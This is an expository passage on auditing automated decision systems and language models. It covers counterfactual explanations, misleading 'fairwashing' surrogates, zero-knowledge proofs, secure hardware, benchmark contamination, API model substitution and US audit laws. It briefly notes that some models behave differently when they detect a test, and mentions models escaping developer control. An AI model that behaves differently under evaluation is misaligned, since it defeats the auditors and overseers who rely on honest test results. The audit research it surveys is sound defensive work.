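An auditor can learn far more from a truthful explanation than from a decision. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) measures the difference for an auditor checking whether a model uses a particular feature, such as a rating of the applicant's neighbourhood, which can stand in for race. The simple method is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in that rating until a pair gets different decisions. If the rating changes the decision in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

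Suppose the lender instead explains each refusal with a counterfactual, the most similar application that it would have approved. Its model approves anyone for whom 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 50, with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 6 and savings of 3 scores 30. The nearest application that scores 50 has an income of 8.4, savings of 6.2 and the same neighbourhood rating. If the model gave that rating any weight, the rating would have changed too. Yadav and colleagues prove that for any linear model, a single truthful counterfactual is enough to show whether the model gives a feature any weight.

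They also tested decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions. The explanation for a decision is the list of questions that led to it. On a tree with 188 nodes, trained on the Adult income data, the auditor needed 11 queries on average to discover that the tree used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. On the largest tree for credit card data, the figures were 54 and 905. Every tree in the experiment used the feature being checked, so these averages only show how many queries it takes to catch a model that uses it. Confirming that a model doesn't use it can take a number of queries proportional to the size of the tree.

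Less informative explanations, such as "anchors", help less. An anchor describes a range of similar applications that would get the same decision. Typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model on the Adult data, but in the worst case an anchor gives no information beyond the decision itself.

All these savings in queries depend on the company being truthful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that if the company takes both its decisions and its explanations from a different model, the auditor can't tell. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them, but checking may take more queries than the explanations save. By their formula, checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 queries. Without explanations, 59 random pairs would have a 95% chance of exposing a feature that matters in 5% of pairs.

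A refused applicant is in a worse position than an auditor because she usually gets only one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away and lies about the reason. They prove that a remote service can always hide a discriminatory reason behind a single false explanation. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant because she belongs to group B, but tells her that it requires an income of $45,000. She earns $40,000, so a lender with that rule would also have refused her, and nothing she can see contradicts the explanation. To expose the lie, she would need a second case, such as an applicant from group A whom the lender approved on the same income, and an auditor can look for such cases.

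### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

An auditor may also ask the company to explain its whole model. Companies often respond with a surrogate, a simpler model such as a short list of rules that makes nearly the same decisions. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company can pick a surrogate that looks much fairer than the model it describes. On the Adult data, the model had a gap of 0.13 between men and women, while a surrogate that agreed with it in 90.8% of cases had a gap of 0.058. On ProPublica's data about reoffending, the model had a gap of 0.17 and another surrogate had a gap of 0.080, but the two agreed in only 74.8% of cases. A tool that ranks features by influence ranked gender second for the Adult model and last for its surrogate.

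High agreement with the model is weak evidence that a surrogate reveals the model's gap between groups, because changing a few decisions can close that gap. The lender that hid most of its gap by reporting 20 refusals in group B as approvals could build the same changes into a surrogate. The surrogate would still agree with the model on 95% of the 400 applicants.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the experiment with four datasets and several kinds of model. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the model still agreed with it in more than 92% of cases on Adult, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card data. The credit card result means little, since those models had an unfairness gap of only about 0.03. The COMPAS models had gaps of about 0.24 to 0.28, so surrogates had to disagree with them more often to hide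 half the gap.

The tailored surrogates matched the model about as well on people outside the group for which the researchers had built them, so an auditor cannot count on new cases to expose them. They also matched other models trained on the same data. The auditor cannot insist on near-perfect agreement either, because honest surrogates agreed with the models only slightly more often than the misleading ones did.

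A misleading surrogate leaves evidence in how closely it matches the model in different groups. The one in the lender example agrees with the model on everyone in group A but on only 90% of group B. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues built a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that measures this difference. In *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), they report that the difference was significantly larger for deliberately misleading surrogates than for honest ones, and that the detector withstood an opponent who knew about it and tried to evade it.

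The detector is of limited use in an audit because it needs the model's real decisions and each person's group, and an auditor who has both can calculate the model's own gap without a surrogate. If the company answers the auditor's queries with the surrogate, the answers will match the surrogate perfectly and the detector will find nothing. An auditor can therefore use explanations to decide where to look, but shouldn't accept them in place of the model's decisions.

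### What an audit can leak

The counterfactual that helped the auditor also revealed the lender's model. It raised income by 2.4 and savings by 3.2, a ratio of 3 to 4, which is the ratio of the model's two weights. The point where the decision changes then gives the cut-off. One explanation was therefore enough for the auditor to reproduce every decision the lender will make with that model.

A model can also be copied from its decisions alone, though this takes more queries. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, cite studies in which researchers closely copied logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks this way, sometimes without any real data. The risk is greatest when the auditor reconstructs the model before measuring its fairness.

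An auditor with white-box access can already see the model's weights, so it doesn't need to copy anything. Casper and colleagues warn that leaked weights could harm the public as well as the company if they enabled misuse. Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably the most valuable secret behind a commercial product.

Audits can also expose the people in the data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the conflict between explanations and privacy. Researchers have used explanations to determine whether a person's record was in the training data, infer sensitive attributes, and reconstruct a complete training set. Some of these attacks worked on types of explanation that commercial products use. The danger is most obvious when the explanation is somebody's record. If the lender explains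 a refusal by showing the most similar applicant it approved, it reveals that person's finances. Showing an invented application, like the counterfactual above, avoids this.

### Auditing by comparison

The September 2026 study by Ajarra and Basu proposes an audit that shows the auditor fewer individual decisions. For each question, the auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the company returns only the difference between its two decisions. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the lender approves only the applicant from group A, −1 if it approves only the one from group B, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer equals the gap in approval rates. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, randomly matched pairs produce a 1 about 42% of the time and a −1 about 12% of the time, so the average is 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30.

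The auditor saves questions by tracking which models remain possible and asking only about pairs on which those models disagree. On COMPAS, with linear models, the estimate was off by 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are negligible for a regulator with a tolerance of 0.05, so the reason to prefer the new method would be confidentiality.

Ajarra and Basu measure lost confidentiality by how much the answers narrow down the possible models. Reducing 1,000 candidates to 20, for example, reveals log₂(1000/20) ≈ 5.6 bits. They report that their method revealed substantially less than an audit that reconstructs the model. They also prove that finding a small set of comparisons that identifies the model is computationally hard in general, but a thief could use a larger set or settle for an approximate copy.

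The protection is weaker than it sounds. An answer of 1 reveals both decisions, because it means the lender would approve the first applicant and refuse the second. In the example above, 54% of pairs reveal both. Only ties hide the decisions, and the auditor may still be able to guess them. If the lender approves 5% of each group, more than 99% of ties are two refusals. The auditor also must not control the pairing. Otherwise, it could put one applicant whose decision it already knew into every pair and work out the other decision each time. Ajarra and Basu therefore fix the method of pairing before the audit starts.

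An auditor who knows only how often each answer occurs can check a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates but can't enforce a minimum ratio between them. Approval rates of 10% and 5% produce the same mix of answers as rates of 95% and 90%. In both cases, 9.5% of random pairs give a 1 and 4.5% give a −1, but the disparate impact ratio is 0.50 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

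Ajarra and Basu also tested a version designed to resist a company that falsifies its answers. When the company falsified each answer with a probability of 40%, the error on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The error of an audit that reconstructs the model rose from 0 to 0.074. The new method asks about many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. This works against random false answers, but a company that always lied about one type of applicant could make the false answer the most common one. The proof doesn't seem to cover this experiment either, because with these settings its formula requires at least 377 similar pairs for each question, and the experiment drew them from sets of 256.

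### Secure ways to give access

Casper and colleagues think companies can give auditors deep access while keeping the weights on their servers. They compare research interfaces, secure rooms and legal duties, and a regulator could combine them.

A research interface lets auditors run white-box tests remotely without letting them copy the weights. OpenAI's service for retraining GPT-3.5 was a limited early example. In one proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Such an interface is hard to design because it isn't obvious which outputs are safe to release. A small subset of the weights reveals little, but the products of the weights and the signals passing through them may let someone reconstruct the model. Companies will therefore object to some requests, and Casper and colleagues want a process for settling these disputes.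 An interface also makes the audit easier to defeat, because the company can see every test and controls the computer that runs it. The company can recognise the auditor at once and easily return different results from those other users would get.

In a secure room on the company's premises, auditors can work with the weights directly and change their tests as they go. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites. On-site audits are expensive, which favours large firms over the journalists and academics who carried out audits like Gender Shades and the analysis of COMPAS. A few days on site may also be too short to follow up an unexpected result.

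Confidentiality duties can protect a company's secrets without limiting what the auditor can examine. Financial auditors already see sensitive records under contracts that penalize leaks, and American law adds rules about their independence. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors do, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. But confidentiality can also keep findings from the public, so the contract should state which results the auditor may publish and should never prevent the auditor from reporting to the supervisory authority. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result from queries alone is weaker evidence than one from a team that examined the weights.

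Whether auditors examine a model in a secure room or query it through an interface, they still have to trust that it is the one customers get. Comparing its answers with decisions volunteers have received would expose a crude substitution. A cryptographic proof could go further by showing that the audited and deployed models are the same without disclosing either.

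## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A lender can keep its model secret and still tie an audit certificate to it. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string computed by feeding the model's weights and a long random number into a hash function. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. The lender can't swap models undetected, because finding a second model with the same string would take far more computing power than anyone has.

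The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement about the sealed model is true and reveals nothing else. An honest lender can always prove a true statement, and a dishonest one has almost no chance of proving a false one.

### How a proof works

Suppose the lender's secret rule is still the one from the previous section, which approves anyone for whom 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 50. The applicant with an income of 6 and savings of 3 has a score s of 30, so the right decision is a refusal, h = 0. The lender writes this calculation as conditions on numbers that the auditor can't see. For whole-number scores, two conditions tie the decision to the score:

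h × (h − 1) = 0

h × (s − 50) + (1 − h) × (49 − s) ≥ 0

The equation forces h to be 0 or 1. In the inequality, a refusal gives 49 − 30 = 19, while an approval would give 30 − 50 = −20 and break the condition. A large neural network needs billions of conditions like these.

The lender encodes the hidden numbers in polynomials and commits to those, because checking the steps of the calculation one by one would reveal the numbers. The auditor then asks for the polynomials' values at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree on at most a million points, so if the auditor picks from a vastly larger range, a false calculation will almost certainly produce a wrong value. Random masks keep the revealed values from giving away the weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, about 1 in 10³¹, for a similar system that proves the outputs of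 language models but doesn't use masks.

### One audit, step by step

A complete audit of the lender could run as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws a random audit set and sends it to the lender.
3. The lender proves that the sealed model's approval rates for the two groups in that set differ by at most 0.05. The auditor learns that the model passed, but not the weights or the individual decisions.
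4. After the audit, every customer receives a decision with a proof that the sealed model produced it from her application.

The lender can no longer pass by changing 20 answers, because it would have to prove a false statement. If it deploys another model afterwards, it can't produce the customers' proofs. The model's flexibility made later changes hard to rule out by queries alone, but the commitment fixes every decision the model would make. The protocol based on private information retrieval fixed only the lender's answers.

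The lender must commit to a model before it sees the audit set. If the auditor uses a public dataset, the lender can train a model that behaves well on those cases and badly on all others, and then truthfully prove that it passes. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues demonstrated this with decision trees in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026). One model was over 99% accurate on the audit set but less than 30% on new cases from the same population. In another experiment, the models' gap between men and women was nearly 0 on the audit set and nearly 1 elsewhere.

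A proof that the lender trained its model correctly wouldn't expose this attack, because the lender did train it correctly, but on data built around the audit set. Two standard statistical tests regularly failed to distinguish the two datasets. Of nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used public data, as the papers proposing those schemes suggest.

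If the steps happen in the right order, a pass supports the same conclusion as a random-sample test of an honest company, with the same sampling error. Suppose a rule allows a model to be wrong at most 5% of the time. With 10,000 new cases, the auditor can pass any model that is wrong on up to 7% of them and conclude that its true error rate is at most 9%. With 40,000 cases, the passing threshold falls to 6% and the upper limit on the true error rate falls to 7%. With either sample size, the chance of failing a compliant model or passing one above the upper limit is less than 1 in 1,000. The auditor needs new cases for each audit because the company has seen the old ones.

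### Proofs about training

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for an audit set. A company using the system proves that it trained a decision tree with an algorithm designed to produce fair trees, without disclosing the tree or the training data. But the company chooses the training data, and Luck and colleagues class the scheme as vulnerable. Customers would need separate proofs that the decisions about them came from that tree.

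*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets outsiders ask questions about a model after training. The company commits to its data and weights, proves that it produced the weights by training on that data, and then answers each question with another proof. For an image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

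The cost of an audit depended heavily on the question. Checking whether a film recommender had ranked an item too low cost $0.42 with 600 samples. Searching 1,020 training images for a copyright holder's work cost $108. Testing how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions cost $8,456 because the company had to train it twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against manipulated training data and reveals the model's architecture.

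### Proofs about real customers

Giving each customer a proof can be slow. FairProof proves that a neural network treats similar people alike, but took about four minutes per customer for a network with only 130 parameters. The later *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) avoids this delay by checking a random sample of decisions afterwards. Its published version (2025) calls the result an online fairness certificate.

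The lender commits to its model and proves that the model is fair on data the lender chose. It then answers customers as usual, except that each customer's software sends the auditor a fingerprint of the application and decision. This takes about 0.23 seconds. At the audit, the lender commits to its records of all these decisions and proves that the gap between groups is small enough. The auditor picks a random sample of ν customers from each group only after this proof. For each sampled customer, the lender must prove that its record matches the fingerprint and that the model it committed to made the decision.

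If the lender has falsified the gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The 2 appears because the lender can split its changes between the two groups. To hide 0.01, it must falsify at least 0.5% of the records in one of them. About 600 checks per group then give a 95% chance of finding a false record. Franzese and colleagues recommend 3,800 per group, which leaves the lender a chance of about 5 in a billion. (One passage in their paper gives this figure for 1,000 per group, but by the formula the chance would be 0.7%.)

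These checks are much harder to evade than planted ones because the lender can't tell which customers the auditor will pick. The audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for a logistic regression. For an image model with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per customer when averaged over a million customers, or about 112 days in total. Proving every decision individually would take about 17 years.

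### A proof without any test cases

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves fairness from the weights and some facts about the population, such as the average income in each group. For the lender's simple rule, if group A's average income is higher by 1 and its average savings by 0.5, its average score is higher by 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. For a neural network, the method sets an upper limit on the gap in the final output by calculating how much each layer could enlarge the initial difference. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

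In exchange for speed, the method gives a limit that may be much higher than the real gap, so a fair model can fail. The method also compares average scores, but a lender usually uses a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. If everyone in group A scored 0.51 and everyone in group B scored 0.49, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.50 would approve all of group A and refuse all of group B. Census averages may also not match those of the people who apply for this lender's loans.

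### Larger models in 2026

In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg could prove every calculation a model with 32 billion parameters performs on a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, an audit with 10,000 such texts would cost $640 and take almost 11 days.

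Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and about 19,000 of them would reveal its weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Solberg compares them with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works for a model with 400.7 billion parameters, although by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. FlashProve hides the weights, but only for a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a successor without that limit.

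Companies can also prove a model's score on a whole test. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a company proves its sealed language model's score on a set of texts, and the auditor doesn't have to run the model. The test texts are public, so the company must commit to its model before it learns which ones the auditor will use.

Solberg's system and FlashProve replace ordinary computer arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers, which can change the model slightly. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The company must therefore serve the whole-number version to its customers too, or the proof will be about a model they don't use.

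The costs in the table come from different machines and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| System | What the company proves | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential-PROFITT* | It used a fair training method | Decision trees and random forests | 0.0005 seconds per customer, by Franzese and colleagues' comparison |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training, and answers to chosen questions | Image classifiers, a small recommender | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |
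| Franzese and colleagues | A small gap among real customers | Any classifier that gives scores | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus 83 minutes for the simplest model |
| Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit on the gap in average scores | Networks with up to 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Solberg | The sealed model produced an answer | Language models with about 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

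### Audits inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change the program inside. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that only the chip holds and the manufacturer vouches for. A remote auditor can check the signature to confirm that the expected program is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls this remote attestation.

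*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a method in which the company and the auditor load the model, the test program and the test data into a secure hardware environment. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Customers can then check that they are using the model that passed.

Running a model on secure hardware is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof because the processor runs the model normally instead of turning it into equations. For large streams of queries, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends checking only a sample of the calculations. It recommends secure hardware where everyone involved trusts it, and zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence people may want to check again later without trusting the hardware.

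An auditor who relies on secure hardware has to trust its manufacturer. If the manufacturer makes a design error, or an attacker extracts a chip's key, someone can sign a false report about a program that never ran. Chips are hardest to protect from people who can open the machine, and the company under audit usually owns it. The auditor could host the machine instead, but then the company would depend on the same chip to keep its weights from the auditor. Godinot and colleagues call secure hardware promising, but think the need to trust the manufacturer and the physical constraints on installing the hardware limit its use in many regulatory settings.

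### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or an attestation shows that a particular program processed particular inputs correctly, but not that the inputs are true. Suppose the lender approved 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. If it records 75 approved applicants from group A as group B, and 75 refused applicants from group B as group A, both groups' recorded approval rates are 45%. The lender can then give a valid proof that the gap is zero.

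Privacy proofs have the same weakness. A company can prove that it trained its model with differential privacy at ε = 1, but Luck and colleagues point out that it can weaken one person's protection by including several copies of their record in the training data. With five copies, the limit on that person's effect rises from a factor of about 2.7 (e) to about 148 (e⁵). The researchers suggest that people could sign their own records to make copies obvious, but they haven't worked out an efficient way to do this.

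A proof also doesn't show that the cases are representative, or that the auditor chose the right measure and population. Franzese and colleagues use real customers to avoid selected data, but they must assume that the lender doesn't invent customers. With the original approval rates of 60% and 30%, the lender could reduce the gap to 0.05 by adding 278 fake applicants to group B and approving them all.

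Some customers may also receive decisions without proofs. Suppose the sealed model approves half of each group, but the lender sends 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group B to a separate office that refuses everyone. The group's real approval rate is then 40%, though every proof is still valid. A regulator could require the lender to issue a proof with every decision, so that a refused applicant who didn't get one would have evidence of a breach. It could also compare the number of proofs with the number of applications in the lender's accounts.

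### Who could make companies take part

An outside auditor can't impose any of these methods, because the company has to produce the proofs or load its model into the hardware. A legislature could require the methods for everyone who sells a certain kind of system, and a banking supervisor with the necessary powers could make them a condition of a lender's licence. A large customer could require them by contract. New York's Local Law 144, the Digital Services Act and the EU AI Act don't require companies to publish a cryptographic commitment to their models.

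A regulator could begin with the commitment alone, which takes almost no computation. If a customer later disputed a decision, an authority with the power to inspect the model could check that it matched the published fingerprint, run the customer's application through it and compare the result with the original decision. Zero-knowledge proofs are needed only for customers, journalists and auditors to whom the company won't show its model.

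## Audits of general-purpose models

The lender's model makes one kind of decision about one kind of applicant. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, has no fixed task, and people use it in ways its developer never planned. Regulators also ask different questions about it. They may want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer follows its own safety rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that testers still struggle to build evaluations that measure what they intend, that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts hardly agree on which risks matter most.

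### What carries over without a fixed task

An auditor of the lender can draw a random sample of applications, but the result of auditing a general-purpose model depends heavily on which requests the auditor chooses to sample. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests, and to 1 in 20 requests from people who are trying hard to get it. If one request in 10,000 comes from such a person, the overall failure rate is 0.0015%. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds of request, it is 2.5%. Both figures are correct, so a company could truthfully advertise the lower one.

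An average failure rate is also the wrong measure if a single failure could cause a disaster. If an audit showed that fewer than 0.1% of requests fail, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail on almost a million of them.

Testers search for failures, and what they find depends on how hard they try. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model a set of real software bugs to fix. The same model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt succeeded.

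A tester who finds nothing dangerous may have made too few attempts, used the wrong tools or written clumsy instructions. A finding that a model lacks a capability is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditors also report how many attempts the testers made, how much time and which tools they had, and whether the company switched off the model's safeguards for the test. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

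Audit results go out of date quickly when a model is updated. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. The first was right 84% of the time and the second 51%, about as good as guessing. An auditor who relied on a test of the first version would have greatly overestimated the second's accuracy on this task, although both were called GPT-4.

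Claims about a company's practices are easier to audit because the auditor has something to sample from. For example, if a company promises a safety review before every change to its models, the auditor can check a random selection of last year's changes. But the company supplies the list of changes and can leave some out.

### What public benchmarks prove

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models. Many benchmarks are public, so a developer can train on the answers, either deliberately or because the text it collected from the internet contained them.

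Test questions are difficult to filter out of training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. The model matched GPT-4's scores on several benchmarks, and the usual filters, which look for matching strings of text, missed the reworded questions. The researchers also found that two widely used training datasets contained 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a popular programming test.

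One way to measure the effect of contamination is to test models on new questions of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination doesn't explain every high score. But a reader can't tell from a published score alone whether contamination raised it.

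Companies can also choose which scores to publish. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released its Llama 4 models. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. Publishing only that score is the same trick as drawing many samples of loan records and submitting the one that looks fairest. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

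The Llama 4 model that ranked highly on the site was also an experimental version tuned for conversation. Its score was real, but people couldn't download that version, and Meta released a different one to the public.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by keeping the test questions secret. If the model runs on the company's computers, this works reliably only once, because the company can record the questions as they arrive. To reuse the questions, the auditor needs either a contract that forbids the company from keeping them or secure hardware that prevents it from doing so.

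### Whether customers get the advertised model

Many companies sell access to language models whose weights are public. A seller can save money by quietly running a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one advertised. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for this substitution. The tester runs the genuine model, sends the same prompts to the seller, and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

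Their best test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the sets:

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose the prompt is a yes-or-no question, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The genuine model says yes 70% of the time and the seller's model 50%. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the seller's model match with probability 0.50, as do one answer from each model. The result is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the models were the same, it would be 0 apart from sampling error. For longer answers, the researchers measured similarity by counting the positions where two texts agree.

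The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations, such as compression, when it used an average of ten answers per prompt. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these.

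A difference means that an audit of the published weights may not apply to that service. It doesn't prove fraud, since the seller may have compressed the model openly or configured it badly. Even such changes can change an audit's result, as with the language model that passed or failed a fairness audit depending on its numerical precision.

A seller who expects a test can make substitution much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests existing methods against sellers who substitute the model for only some requests, or who recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model. Methods that rely on the text of the answers did poorly against subtle or adaptive substitution. In the yes-or-no example, if a seller diverts a fifth of requests to the cheaper model, 66% of the answers are yes. The difference from the genuine model shrinks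 from 20 percentage points to 4, so a tester needs about 25 times as many answers to detect it.

Cai and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word gives stronger evidence, but many services don't provide those probabilities. They also discuss secure hardware as a solution.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to be harder for the service to recognise. The tester sends the service ordinary prompts, runs each prompt many times on the genuine model, and scores every answer. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the genuine model's answers. If its answers bunch together at the top or bottom, something has changed. This test detected substitutions more often than earlier methods with the same number of queries. Choosing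 the queries adaptively can reduce the number needed.

All of these comparisons require a trustworthy copy of the model. If the model's weights are secret, only the company has one. Anyone else can only repeat old questions, which may show that the model has changed but not whether the new version is more dangerous.

### What the laws require

US legislators have mostly turned to audits of companies' safety practices. The table compares the main measures as of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress, and the EU code is voluntary.

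| Measure | Who approves the auditor | What the auditor may see | Legal effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Nobody; the company picks one that meets the act's conditions | All materials reasonably necessary, under a May 2026 amendment | Meets the duty to have an audit; the Attorney General still decides whether to sue |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state designates some auditors and registers the rest | Whatever the company agrees to show | Relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm |
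| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Nobody | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Meets the duty to have an audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A new official in the Commerce Department | The same, with unredacted material | No legal shield for the developer |
| EU code of practice | Nobody; the company picks qualified evaluators | The model, with access suited to the test | Helps to demonstrate compliance |

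### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require these audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar safety laws for large developers, but neither requires an audit. The Illinois act passed by 52 votes to 5 in one chamber and 110 to 0 in the other (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws of this kind.

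The act applies to "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The audit duty covers developers of these models whose annual revenue is above $500 million. From January 2028, each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. An independent auditor must check every year whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and must explain any deviations. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

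The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the rules on independence and access matter a great deal. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the Senate adopted in May, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. It lets the auditor read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The developer also redacts the audit report before publishing it and sending it to the state, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

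The biggest limitation is that the developer writes the framework. Suppose the developer decides that a model is dangerous only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a weapon, then releases a model that can guide a biology student. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework. The audit would still be useful, because developers sometimes break their promises, but it wouldn't show that the promises were good enough.

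### California: approved auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Fox-Sowell (2026) nevertheless calls them "new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditor, the "independent verification organization". By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what expertise and independence they need, and how they can lose it. The law lets an approved auditor accept the market rate from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It gives the auditor no right to see anything, so a company that dislikes an auditor's questions can presumably hire another or none at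 all.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register with the agency. To register, auditors must describe their services, standards and methods, but they don't have to pass an examination. The state must announce that registration isn't an endorsement. A journalist who tests a chatbot from outside probably wouldn't need to register, because the test doesn't assess internal controls.

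The law also has sensible independence rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited matter at the company in the past 12 months. Nobody may seek a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law doesn't. Licensed accountants can meet most of these rules by following their profession's own rules.

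Every report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access, which would help readers distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, whereas even New York City's weak hiring law requires employers to publish a summary of the audit.

Virginia has only told a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

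### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. The House referred it to committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require two kinds of audit.

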